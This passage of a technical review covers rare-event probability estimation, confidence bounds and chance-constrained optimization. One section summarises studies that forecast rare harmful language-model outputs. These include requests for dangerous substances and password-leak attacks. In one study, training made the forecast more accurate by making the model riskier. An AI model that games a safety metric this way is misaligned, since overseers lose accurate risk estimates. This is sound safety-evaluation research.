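The first-order estimate was always too high, by a factor of about three to four, and the second-order estimate was close to the simulation. But changing from one normal distribution to a mixture raised the harm probability more than a hundredfold. The upper bound under the normal model, 1.9 in a million, is at least 30 times lower than the simulated probability under either mixture, because the bound accounts for errors in the shape of the boundary but not for a wrong model of the inputs.

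The approximations also worked when an optimizer used them to choose portfolios. Under the normal model, with a limit of 100 in a million, the portfolio chosen using the first-order estimate had a true probability of 77 in a million, and the one chosen using the second-order estimate had a true probability of 95 in a million.

### Forecasting failures of language models

A company can test a language model on thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the smaller number of queries to the larger. For each test query, they calculate the probability q that the model gives a particular harmful answer, which can be informative even if the model never gives that answer in testing. They convert q to the score −ln(−ln q), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line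 to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, so the method assumes k = 0.

Their main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries per substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores were off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten.

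Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries with a q above a fixed level, which is closer to a harm probability. Forecasts from their method were off by an average factor of six or seven, and those from the normal fit by an average factor of more than 2,000. Both methods used the same queries, so the difference comes from the choice of tail model.

Their forecasts of the highest q were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. That is reassuring for a single model chosen in advance. But if a developer compared ten equally risky models with independent forecast errors and picked the one with the lowest forecast, that forecast would be too low 98% of the time.

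The paper includes one selection task, which uses forecasts to predict which of two query-writing models would find the more dangerous query within a fixed budget. The predictions were correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were correct 79% of the time.

### Later tests of the forecasts

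*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for each of the eleven models was too low for at least one deployment size. At each model's worst size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246. These figures exaggerate the usual error because they use the worst size for each model and a smaller test set than any in the original paper. With 5,000 test prompts and five different scores, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the scores.

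Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts caused by random noise, the curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the test set. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Missing kinds of input make the forecast too low. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks.

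They then trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. Training could do this by making the model riskier. Without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. When training used only changes that would lower a prompt's risk score, the error fell by a factor of about 60 and the risk fell too.

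Ordinary safety training is more like optimizing for a low forecast, since it lowers the risk scores directly. In the password experiment, it lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 powers of ten and made the forecast somewhat more accurate. But the training data included the rare attacks. Optimizing on ordinary prompts alone would have put no pressure on the model to resist them.

Jones and colleagues mostly tracked the probability of one fixed answer to a query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* avoids this limitation by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. Rewording one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model raised this probability from about one in a million to 19%. Estimates from 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. However, this is a short extrapolation, to a set only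 2.3 times as large, and versions of the same request could appear in both sets.

### Limiting the error

One defence is to replace the estimate with an upper bound from the *profile likelihood*. For each candidate harm probability p, the engineer finds the values of σ and k that fit the near-misses best while giving p. The upper bound, at a one-sided confidence level of about 95%, is the largest p whose log-likelihood is within 1.35 of the best fit. Profile-likelihood intervals usually extend much further above the estimate than below it, because a slightly heavier tail fits the data almost as well.

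With 100 near-misses and an estimated harm probability of one in a million, the upper bound is about 20 in a million by a rough calculation. This is not much better than the bound of 30 in a million from 100,000 harm-free trials, which needs no tail model. Assuming an exponential tail lowers the bound to about 3 in a million, but that bound is valid only if the assumption is right.

A profile bound covers uncertainty about σ and k, but not the possibility that the tail changes shape beyond the data. To account for that, an engineer can take the worst case over a set of nearby tail models. Allowing any k up to 0.2 with σ fixed raises the estimate in the worked example from 1 to 13 in a million. A more general set contains every distribution within a certain relative entropy of the fitted tail. A relative entropy of 0.014 permits ten times the estimated probability of harm, and 100 near-misses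 are barely enough to detect a difference that small. Schwarzer and Niekum prove the related result that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in relative entropy and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. The engineer therefore has to use knowledge of the system to limit the possible tail shapes, and an optimizer may still find a plan whose tail falls outside those limits.

Sampling directly at intermediate levels gives more protection because it replaces part of the assumption with data. For the steering assistant, the engineer could choose the severity that the fitted curve gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exceeded. About 17 of 500,000 plain simulations would exceed that severity, while the curve predicts five. Importance sampling or splitting can reach such levels with fewer runs.

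A shorter extrapolation also depends less on the shape parameter, k. When extrapolating from 1 in 100,000 to one in a million, using a k of 0.2 instead of 0 raises the estimated harm probability by a factor of 1.5. The same change raises it by a factor of 13 when the extrapolation starts from 1 in 1,000. Intermediate sampling still misses harms that have no near-misses, so the engineer has to look for those separately, for example by making components fail on purpose.

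### When nothing else is affordable

Sampling the harm is sometimes impractical. Jones and colleagues point out that testing a model on billions of queries before release is infeasible, while extending a fitted line to that scale requires no further queries. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during testing. For a physical system without a good simulator, a log of near-misses may be the only evidence available.

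In those cases, an extrapolated figure is better than assuming a probability of zero because no harm has been observed. The figure is safest to use for rejecting plans. If extrapolating from near-misses gives a harm probability of 50 in a million, a hidden second cause of harm can only raise that probability, though the true value could still be lower if severe outcomes become rare faster than the fit predicts. A low figure is weaker evidence that a plan is safe, especially after an optimizer has searched for ways to reduce the near-misses used to calculate it.

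## Screening plans by an upper confidence bound

Instead of comparing the estimate with the risk limit, an engineer can compare a more cautious number. An *upper confidence bound* is a number, computed from the samples, that lies above the true harm probability with a stated frequency, such as 95%. Write p⁺(a) for the bound on plan a. The screening rule is then:

maximise U(a) over all plans a with p⁺(a) ≤ r

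Under this rule, too little testing counts against a plan. A plan with no harms in 1,000 plain simulations has an estimate of zero, which passes any limit, but its 95% upper confidence bound is about 3 in 1,000.

### Counting harms in plain simulations

If n plain simulations produce k harms, the exact bound is the largest p at which k or fewer harms would still have a probability of at least β:

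Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ β, summing j from 0 to k

The upper confidence bound has confidence level 1 − β. With no harms in n runs, it is the largest harm probability p for which (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ β, which is about ln(1/β)/n. For 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is 3.0, so a plan needs 3.0 million runs without a harm to meet a limit of one in a million.

A 95% bound on each plan is not enough when screening a long list of plans. If a thousand plans all have harm probabilities just over the limit and each gets 3.0 million runs, about 50 of them will pass. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error among the plans, so each of a thousand plans gets β = 0.05/1,000.

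| Harms allowed | Runs for one plan | Runs per plan for a thousand plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 9.9 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 12.5 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 14.7 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 16.8 million |

The engineer has to choose the row before testing. A test that allows more harms requires more runs but rejects fewer safe plans. In a list of a thousand plans, one with a true harm probability of 0.1 in a million passes the zero-harm test 37% of the time and the three-harm test 91% of the time.

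### Why the cost grows with the logarithm

A plan over the limit r survives n runs without a harm with a probability below (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of M such plans survives is at most the sum of their separate chances:

M(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ δ whenever n ≥ ln(M/δ)/r

With a limit of one in a million, each extra million runs multiplies a dangerous plan's chance of passing the screen by 0.37. Screening ten times as many plans therefore takes only 2.3 million more runs per plan. A million plans take 16.8 million runs each. A grid of ten settings with 100 values each contains 10²⁰ plans, which take 49 million runs each.

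Luedtke and Ahmed proved this result for chance constraints in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*. Their optimizer tests every plan on the same sample of circumstances and keeps those that never fail. This makes the plans' results strongly dependent, but the sum of the separate chances is still an upper limit. Sharing the sample avoids drawing new circumstances for each plan, but the optimizer still has to simulate every plan in every circumstance, so a thousand plans take 9.9 billion simulations. The guarantee also covers every surviving plan, so it holds even if the optimizer doesn't find the best one.

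Luedtke and Ahmed also analysed samples in which a decision may fail a share α of the time, where α is below the limit. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the outcomes, and obtained

n ≥ ln(M/δ)/(2(r − α)²)

This is reasonable for limits of 1% to 5%, which they mainly had in mind for this version. For a limit of one in a million and α set to half that limit, Hoeffding's inequality would require 20 trillion runs for each of a thousand plans. The exact binomial calculation requires about 53 million per plan. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as a coin toss, while a rare harm has a far smaller variance.

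For a continuous range of plans, an older result by other researchers applies only if the problem is convex. With ten adjustable quantities, a limit of one in a million and 95% confidence, the formula Luedtke and Ahmed quote gives about 296 million samples. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that each sample adds a constraint to the optimization problem, so the problem soon becomes too large to solve.

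With 9.9 million runs and no harms allowed, a plan whose harm probability is exactly at the limit passes the screen once in 20,000 attempts. The most useful acceptable plan will often be close to the limit, and when it is, the screen will almost always reject it.

### Choosing freely among the plans that pass

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, built a general screening method from the same idea. For each option, they test the hypothesis that its risk is over the limit, and they admit the option if they can reject that hypothesis. A correction for multiple testing limits the chance of admitting even one option whose risk is over the limit. The user may then pick any admitted option, even after comparing them on the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

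Their method also allows corrections that need fewer runs than Bonferroni's. In *fixed-sequence testing*, the engineer puts the plans in order beforehand, tests each at the full 95% level and stops at the first failure. At most 5% of such sequences admit a bad plan, because the earliest bad plan in the order must pass its test before any other bad plan can be tested. Suppose every plan has a true harm probability of 0.1 in a million. With 7.8 million runs per plan and three harms allowed, the sequence admits about 120 plans on average before it stops, using less than half as many runs per plan as the Bonferroni test.

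If the engineer starts with the most useful plans and they are dangerous, the sequence will probably stop at once. A better order starts with the plans that look safest by a quick estimate, as long as that estimate comes from separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe starting at several places in the order and splitting the 5% among them.

All these corrections assume that the engineer listed the plans before testing. An optimizer that proposes new plans after seeing the results needs further precautions.

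### Mean plus two standard errors

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs, but the binomial bound doesn't apply to its weighted results. The usual substitute is the estimate plus two standard errors. In the two-region example, about 90% of samples of 1,000 draws contain no camera collision, and for these the bound is 0.21 in a million, about a fifth of the true value. The bound is therefore too low about 90% of the time, when it should be too low only about 2% of the time.

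Skewed weights cause this. For n independent draws, the covariance between the sample average and the sample variance is μ₃/n, where μ₃ is the third central moment, which is positive when the long tail is on the high side. Runs with low estimates therefore tend to have small standard errors, so the bound adds only a small margin when a large one is needed.

*Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) measured the effect by repeating simulations and counting how often the reported intervals contained the true value. With heavy-tailed weights, the intervals from ordinary importance sampling and from Vehtari and colleagues' smoothing method contained it far less often than stated. The paper's own Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage, though this is not guaranteed.

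### Bounds that use the largest weight

A bound can allow for heavy draws that did not occur if the engineer knows how heavy they could be. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, adapted an *empirical Bernstein bound* for this purpose. Let W be the largest possible contribution of a draw and V the sample variance of the contributions. The bound is

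p⁺ = p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

(The theorem as printed has a misplaced root sign, so this form follows from its proof instead.) In the two-region example, W is 0.008. For the run without a camera collision, the second term is only 0.02 in a million, but the third is 69 in a million.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive tighter bounds from an imaginary game. To test whether the harm probability could be m, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that it is lower. Each draw with contribution y multiplies the capital by

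1 + c(m − y)/(W − m)

where c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the capital at stake. If the true harm probability is m, the average of y is m and the game is fair. A gambler who stops on reaching a capital of 20 still has an average of at most 1, so the chance of ever getting there is at most 1 in 20. Therefore, if the capital reaches 20, the engineer can rule out m with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the smallest m that the game rules out.

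With nearly everything at stake, the logarithm of the capital after the run without a camera collision is about

(1,000m − 0.0002)/0.008

where 0.0002 is the sum of the contributions. It reaches ln 20 when m is about 24 in a million. The screen therefore refuses the plan at a limit of 0.5 in a million, correctly, although the estimate is well under it.

| Method | 95% upper bound (per million) |
|---|---|
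| Estimate plus two standard errors | 0.21 |
| Betting with nearly full stakes | 24 |
| Betting with half stakes | 48 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 69 |
| Hoeffding | 310 |

Full stakes give the lowest bound here, but a single camera collision would wipe out the capital and make the bound useless. With half stakes, a collision only halves the capital. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest never staking more than half or three quarters, and adjusting the stakes to the variance seen so far. In their simulations, betting gave narrower intervals than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds, especially for skewed data with low variance.

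No valid method using only W can give a bound much below 24 in a million from 1,000 draws. A region with weight 0.008 that the proposal hits on average 3 times in 1,000 draws would add 24 in a million to the harm probability, and a run of 1,000 draws would still miss it 5% of the time. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so about 30,000 draws without a camera collision would be enough for a limit of one in a million, a hundredth as many as plain simulation would need.

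### Knowing the largest weight

That saving depends on where the figure of 0.008 comes from. It can't be the largest weight among the harmful draws in the sample. In the run without a camera collision, that weight was 0.0000004, which would give a bound of about 0.2 in a million and admit the plan.

W can't be the largest weight over all circumstances either. Weights average 1 under the proposal, so the largest is at least 1. In the two-region example, the harmless draws have weights of about 2. If the engineer can't rule out harm in those circumstances, W is 2, and the bound after 1,000 draws is about 6,000 in a million. Screening at one in a million would then take about 6 million draws, twice as many as plain simulation.

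So a bound based on the largest weight saves draws only if the engineer knows that harm can't occur where the weights are large. In the two-region example, the engineer must know that every crash involves either hard braking or a camera failure. The mixture over both edges of the track also has a low cap, but only because the engineer knows where both edges are. A defensive mixture doesn't require such knowledge, but its cap is above 1.

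Dietrich and colleagues used a defensive mixture in their tests. For a simulated quadrotor drone that failed in about 1.37% of cases, a million draws from the mixture gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a million plain simulations. This gain was possible because failures were common and the variance mattered more than the cap. With the same mixture and a limit of one in a million, the last term of the formula alone would require about 10 million draws at 95% confidence.

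For some proposals, the weight has no upper bound. Li and colleagues give the example of a standard normal target and a normal proposal with the same mean and variance 1/2. The weight is then exp(x²/2)/√2, which grows without limit as x moves away from zero, and its variance is infinite.

A plan's harmful circumstances also determine its cap, so the engineer may have to derive a new cap for each plan. Tong and colleagues similarly say that a proposal may not suit the next decision the optimizer tries. According to *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019), importance sampling can sometimes reduce the variance for all decisions at once by exploiting the structure of the particular problem.

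### Stopping early

Checking an ordinary bound repeatedly during testing, and continuing whenever the result is unclear, makes it more likely that an unsafe plan will pass. Suppose a plan's harm probability is just over the limit of one in a million, and the engineer passes it if there are no harms after 3.0 million runs, at most one after 4.7 million, and so on. Each check alone has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the plan, but the chance that it passes at least one of the first five checks is 12%.

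*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same temptation in experiments that compare decision policies. Its solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold together with the stated probability. The betting bounds have this property because the argument limits the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20. The draws need not be independent, as long as each has the right average given the earlier ones, so the engineer can improve the proposal while sampling if the cap continues to hold. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) builds similar sequences from a sharper inequality by Bentkus, and these also require a known range.

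For plain simulations with 90% of the capital at stake, the capital after n runs and k harms is about

exp(0.9nr) × 0.1ᵏ

With a limit of one in a million, a single plan passes after 3.3 million runs if there are no harms, and each harm adds 2.6 million runs to that. A plan with a true harm probability of 0.1 in a million will eventually pass, after an average of 4.5 million runs. If a thousand plans are tested, the capital must reach 20,000, and the same plan needs an average of 14.8 million runs. The fixed test takes 16.8 million runs, and the plan would still fail it 9% of the time. But with these stakes, a plan with a harm probability of half the limit has only about a 50% chance of ever passing a single-plan test, so the engineer also needs a rule for when to give up on a plan.

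The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also does not require knowing the largest weight. They give the example of a medical trial in which most weights are 5 but a small high-risk group has weights of 1,000, so a bound based on the maximum would be needlessly wide. To get an upper bound on the probability of harm, the method finds a lower bound on the probability of safety and subtracts it from 1. This does not help with rare harms. In the two-region example, the weights of the safe draws have a standard deviation of about 1, so 1,000 draws can only bring the upper bound down to about 5%.

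### A test by the German Aerospace Center

*Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* (Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues, 2025) applies hypothesis testing with importance sampling to automated driving. The null hypothesis is that the probability of a critical event is at or above the limit, and the system passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. A search first divides the range of driving situations into cells, with smaller cells where situations look more critical. Importance sampling then draws from every cell, with somewhat more weight on the critical ones. The upper bound is the estimated probability plus a multiple of its standard error.

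In their main experiment, a car with adaptive cruise control follows a vehicle that brakes suddenly. The leading vehicle's speeds before and after braking vary between simulations, and an event is critical if the car comes too close. Each test used 1,000 simulations, 150 of them for the search. All 40 repeats of the method produced at least one critical event, while most repeats of plain simulation produced none. One repeat of the method gave a 95% interval from 30 to 98 in a million. For plain simulation with no critical event, the exact binomial interval extends to 3,680 in a million.

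The binomial interval is valid whatever the system does, but the narrow interval relies on the standard error, which requires the sample to be representative of the weights. With 850 draws and a largest weight of at least 1, a guaranteed bound that allows for harm anywhere can't be below about 3,500 in a million. The narrow interval therefore depends on the search having found all the critical situations, which is plausible with two varying speeds but harder to rely on with more inputs.

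When Henning-Günther and colleagues let four quantities vary, one of 20 repeats had such a large variance that the method's average variance was higher than plain simulation's, though the median was much lower. They attribute this to skewness, a general problem of importance sampling. A run with high variance may be the one that found the main danger, as in the two-region example, so comparing interval widths doesn't show how often the upper bound falls below the true probability.

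### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse was Bayesian. Before testing, the engineer describes which harm probabilities are plausible (the *prior*), then combines the prior with each estimate and uses the results to choose a plan. This pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, and pulls noisy ones further.

Suppose the errors follow the multiplicative model with a known s, and the logarithms of the true harm probabilities are normal with standard deviation τ around a median m. Then the average harm probability of plans with estimate p̂ is

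E[p | p̂] = m¹⁻ᵇ × p̂ᵇ × exp(bs²), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

With a median of 1 in 100,000 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten (τ = 2.3), an estimate of 1 in a million becomes 1.4 in a million if s = 0.5, 3.3 if s = 1 and 9.6 if s = 1.5. This adjustment largely removes the optimizer's tendency to select plans with noisy estimates.

If the prior is right and the errors are independent, the method needs no correction for the number of plans. The formula already conditions on a plan's estimate, so picking a plan because of its estimate adds no further error.

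### False admissions and useful plans refused

The next table compares the two approaches on a thousand plans drawn from this prior, with s = 1 and a limit of one in a million. On average, 159 of the plans are truly within the limit. The confidence bounds use the known s but not the prior.

| Rule for admitting a plan | Admitted | Admitted but over the limit | Safe plans refused |
|---|---|---|---|
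| Estimate under the limit | 236 | 94 | 17 |
| Bayesian average under the limit | 99 | 12 | 72 |
| 95% upper bound under the limit | 58 | 2.5 | 103 |
| At most a 5% Bayesian probability of being over | 36 | 0.5 | 124 |
| Upper bound corrected for a thousand plans | 7 | practically none | 152 |

The Bayesian average admits half as many plans as a raw estimate does, and makes an eighth as many false admissions. It still admits some plans that are probably safe but might be well over the limit. In *Invidious Comparisons*, a study of school and hospital rankings, Gu and Koenker (2021) favour selecting by the probability of being beyond a threshold, as the fourth rule does. They also warn that when the noise is as large as the true differences, even the best possible rule may give a selected item only about even odds of belonging in the top group.

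The corrected upper bound rules out nearly all the safe plans because the estimates are noisy. With s = 0.1, the same bound would be only about 1.5 times the estimate, and most safe plans would pass. Making the estimates more accurate therefore helps more than choosing a cleverer rule.

### When the prior is wrong

The upper bounds keep their error rates whatever plans are on the list, but the Bayesian rules do not. Suppose all thousand plans have a true harm probability of 1 in 100,000, while the engineer still assumes a spread of a factor of ten. On raw estimates, 36 of them pass. With the Bayesian average, the chance that at least one passes is 45%, and with the corrected upper bound it is below one in a million.

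The engineer can try to learn the prior from the list. In this case the estimates vary no more than their errors explain, so the fitted spread would be close to zero and the method would refuse every plan. Gu and Koenker recommend fitting the prior without assuming that it is normal, since its tails strongly affect the correction. They use Tweedie's formula, which in the notation here is

E[ln p | y] = y + s² f′(y)/f(y), where y = ln p̂ + s²/2

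and f is the density of y over the whole list. With a normal prior, the correction grows in proportion to the distance from the median. With exponential tails it settles at a constant factor, and with heavier tails it shrinks towards nothing.

For example, suppose that s = 1.5, the median is 1 in 100,000, and y corresponds to an estimate of 1 in 100 million. A normal prior with τ = 2.3 raises the estimate by a factor of about 8. A prior with exponential tails and the same standard deviation raises it by a factor of about 4, and a Cauchy prior, which has very heavy tails, by about 2. An optimizer selects plans with the lowest estimates, and the list has the fewest plans in that range from which to learn the shape of the tail.

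Shrinkage also requires the right s. In a typical run of the two-region example, the s estimated from the sample is about 0.03, so shrinkage barely changes the estimate of 0.2 in a million, and the plan passes.

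## Running the estimator inside a search for plans

The corrections for screening many plans depend on the number of plans, but a search has no fixed list to count. It estimates one plan's harm probability, uses the result to choose the next plan, and may repeat this thousands of times. Sampling errors therefore affect which plans the search reaches as well as which one it picks.

### A good proposal depends on the plan

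Different plans fail in different circumstances, so a proposal that suits one plan can be useless for another. The search needs good estimates to find the best plan, but getting them requires a proposal designed for that plan. Lam and Meesena call this problem the "curse of circularity". Earlier researchers dealt with it by refitting the proposal at every step, as if the current plan were the final one. They proved that this eventually gives about the same variance as a proposal tuned to the best plan from the start, but the proof does not show how many samples this takes.

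Lam and Meesena study searches that minimise

F(x) = f(x) + γp(x)

where f(x) is the average cost of plan x, p(x) measures its extreme risk (here, its harm probability), and γ is the weight on that risk. They recommend a γ of about 1/p(x\*), where x\* is the best plan, so that neither term swamps the other. If the best plan has a harm probability of one in a million, γ is about a million.

Lam and Meesena search with stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the method estimates the slope of F from a small batch of samples, multiplies the slope by a step size, and moves the plan downhill by that amount. They prove that the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially as harm gets rarer, even with an excellent proposal refitted at every step.

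### Steps that overshoot

One of the paper's examples has two adjustable quantities, u and v, with f = u² + v and harm probability p = exp(−u − v). When γ is a million, the best plan is u = 0.5 and v = 13.3, and its harm probability is one in a million. If the search starts at u = 3.45 and v = 0, where the harm probability is about 3%, the slope of f + γp in the direction of v is about −31,600.

A step size of 0.1 sends v to about 3,160. Harm is practically impossible there, so the slope is only 1 and each later step brings v back by 0.1. The search needs about 31,500 steps to get within 5% of the best objective. With a step size of 0.01, v overshoots a tenth as far but returns a tenth as fast, so the search still takes about 30,000 steps. With a step size of 0.0001, v does not overshoot, but it moves so slowly that the search takes nearly as long. The best constant step size, about 0.0005,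 takes about 3,000 steps.

These figures assume exact slopes, so better sampling would not reduce them. They arise because the slope of the penalty varies with harm probability, which differs enormously between plans.

### Starting from a safe plan

Lam and Meesena's remedy is a *safe start*, a first plan whose risk is already about as low as the best plan's, or lower. In the example, the plan u = 0, v = 20 has a harm probability of about 2 in a billion. Starting there with a step size of 0.1, the search gets within 5% of the best objective in about 50 steps. Lam and Meesena prove that a safe start prevents the exponential growth in samples for convex problems with accurate enough slope estimates.

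They illustrate this by searching for an extreme quantile, the value x that a standard normal variable Z exceeds with a tiny probability 1 − q. It is the x that minimises

x + E[max(Z − x, 0)]/(1 − q)

Searches that started below the quantile failed at every step size unless they started very close to it. From x = 0, a step size of 0.00001 made slow progress, 0.0001 overshot to about 5.4, and 0.001 or more sent x far off the plot. After the overshoot, each step could bring x back by at most 0.0001, or 0.2 over the 2,000 steps that Lam and Meesena allowed. Searches that started above the quantile nearly always converged with a well-chosen step size.

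Importance sampling was still necessary with a safe start. Starting from x = 10, the search with importance sampling settled near the quantile, while the search with plain samples became unstable. Plain samples almost never exceed a high x, so the estimated slope is nearly always 1 and x drifts down. One rare exceedance then makes the estimated slope hugely negative, which moves x far up. Lam and Meesena had to use batches 10,000 times larger to make the plain search equally stable.

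A portfolio test gave the same pattern. Lam and Meesena tried 24 combinations of starting point, sampler and step size, running each 100 times. Only two succeeded, in 100 and 98 of their runs, and both used a safe starting point and importance sampling.

A search can start from a plan that is safe but nearly useless. For a neural network that classifies telescope images, Lam and Meesena changed one number in the final layer so that the network almost always gave the same answer. Random noise then rarely changed its answers, although its accuracy was only 67%. Gradient descent reached their targets for accuracy and robustness at two step sizes when it started from this network, but at none when it started from an ordinarily trained one. Adam, a method that rescales each step, reached the targets from the ordinary network at two step sizes, so a safe start is not always necessary.

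### Convergence and selection bias

Lam and Meesena's results concern how quickly a search converges on the best plan. They do not bound the selection bias in the final plan's estimate.

Even when the search converges successfully, the plan it finds can differ in risk from the best plan. In the two-quantity example, a plan within 5% of the best objective can have 2.7 times the best plan's harm probability, because the penalty for the extra risk is small compared with the rest of the objective.

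The guarantee also requires unbiased slope estimates with a limited relative error at every plan the search might visit. A sampler that misses a failure region breaks this condition. On the track, a search that uses the one-sided sampler will drift towards the lower edge even if it starts at the centre, the safest position.

### Bayesian optimization for very reliable designs

In the search by Buckingham and colleagues for the design that best withstands manufacturing errors, each simulation is expensive, so the search has to manage with few of them. Their method, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the simulations so far. The model predicts the result of any new simulation and gives the uncertainty of the prediction. They propose two ways to choose the next simulation:

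- **TS-MR** draws one random function that is consistent with the data and finds the design that would be most reliable if that function were correct. It then simulates a manufacturing error that is both fairly likely and hard to classify as safe or failing.
- **KG-MR** picks the simulation expected to lead to the largest improvement in the logarithm of the best design's predicted failure probability.

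They avoid the circularity by using the same broad proposal for every design, a normal distribution with three times the true standard deviation. On the track, its draws reach both edges, and about 4,100 of them give a relative error of 10% whether the vehicle is at position 0 or −1.

The number of draws needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. If a flat boundary cuts off a harmful region with a probability of one in a million, random sampling from the broad proposal needs about 15,000 draws to reach a 10% error with two inputs. With 16 inputs it needs about 860 million, more than plain Monte Carlo. Buckingham and colleagues use evenly spread points instead of random ones, which should reduce these numbers. Harm spread over several regions is also easier to estimate.

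They tested the methods on 12 problems with two to 16 inputs, running each method 30 times per problem. The best designs in the main tests had failure probabilities between one in a million and one in 100 million. The more accurate of two versions of KG-MR was best or joint best on 10 of the 12 problems. TS-MR often did nearly as well with much less computation, but it made no progress on a ten-input problem with 1,024 local minima. Two older methods often wasted simulations on parts of the failure boundary far from any good design.

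The search finally chooses the design with the lowest *posterior mean* failure probability, which is an average over all the functions that are plausible under the model. This makes the search less likely to pick a design just because there is little data on it. Suppose the model predicts that an altered design is 5 units inside the safe range. The chance of failure is about 0.3 in a million if the prediction has a standard deviation of 1, but 0.6% if the standard deviation is 2. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse works the same way, and both remedies depend on the model being right.

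Some selection bias remains because the program minimizes the posterior mean over one finite set of sampled manufacturing errors. With two inputs, the set has 1,024 points, and the search can pick a design that looks good only on those points. Buckingham and colleagues therefore evaluated each chosen design on the true test function with about a million points, although they drew these from the same broad proposal distribution.

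### Searches that rarely see a failure

Topology optimization determines where to put material inside a block, such as a beam, and can involve thousands of adjustable quantities. *Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory* (Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent with ten simulations per step. If the failure probability is one in 1,000, ten simulations contain no failure 99% of the time. When that happens, the program reuses stored failures from recent steps or, if necessary, the last gradient it calculated. Every 20 steps, it uses splitting to re-estimate the failure probability.

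The search starts with a completely solid block, which is heavy but meets the reliability limit. This is in effect a safe start, though Maghazeh and colleagues do not use the term.

De, Maute and Doostan (2021), in *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients*, had earlier used a similar scheme with a different way of estimating the slope. They used a two-bar truss with one random load to test how often the failure probability needs to be re-estimated. Estimating it every 50 or 100 steps gave almost the same design as a reference calculation that estimated it at every step. Estimating it every 500 steps gave a final truss that used 45% more material than the reference. The method also worked when the failure probability was limited to 1 in 100,000, the closest either study came to one in a million.

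Several final designs failed more often than the limit allowed. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, De and colleagues' main beam designs had failure probabilities of 1.2 to 1.7 in 1,000. In two of Maghazeh and colleagues' three examples, the program used a target of half the limit as a precaution, but the final designs still failed about 1.2 times as often as the limit allowed.

De and colleagues blame the penalty, which is

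(κ/2) × max(0, ln p̂ − ln r)²

where κ is its weight and r is the limit. The slope of this penalty is zero at the limit, so the search settles slightly above it, where the penalty is strong enough to balance the savings in material. Lucky low estimates are probably a smaller cause. An overestimate increases the penalty, while an underestimate cannot take it below zero, so on average the noise makes the designs slightly safer. Using a stricter limit inside the search helped. When De and colleagues halved it, two beam designs came out at 0.57 and 0.96 in 1,000.

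Both teams could check their designs with 200,000 or fewer plain simulations. A shortfall of this size would be much harder to notice for a one-in-a-million event.

### Shared samples or new ones

An engineer can test every plan on the same set of sampled circumstances or draw new ones at each step. Similar plans have similar errors on a shared set, so the search can compare them more reliably than it could with new samples, which give the estimates independent errors.

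The table uses the multiplicative error model with s = 1 and assumes that two plans tested on the same set share three quarters of the variance. The dangerous plan has ten times the allowed harm probability, and the search checks it repeatedly.

| | Shared set | New samples each time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correctly preferring a plan with half the risk | 84% | 69% |
| Chance that the dangerous plan passes at least once in 20 checks | 3.6% | 52% |
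| Chance that it passes at least once in 100 checks | 3.6% | 97% |

If each estimate uses new samples, a search that stops at the first estimate under the limit is therefore risky, because it can stay near a dangerous plan until an estimate falls below the limit by chance. A search that stores its lowest estimate and compares every new plan with it is also risky, but re-estimating the current plan with new samples at each comparison avoids this problem. Gradient descent is less vulnerable to both problems because it follows slopes whose errors tend to average out over many steps. De and colleagues call independent samples at each step the key condition for their method.

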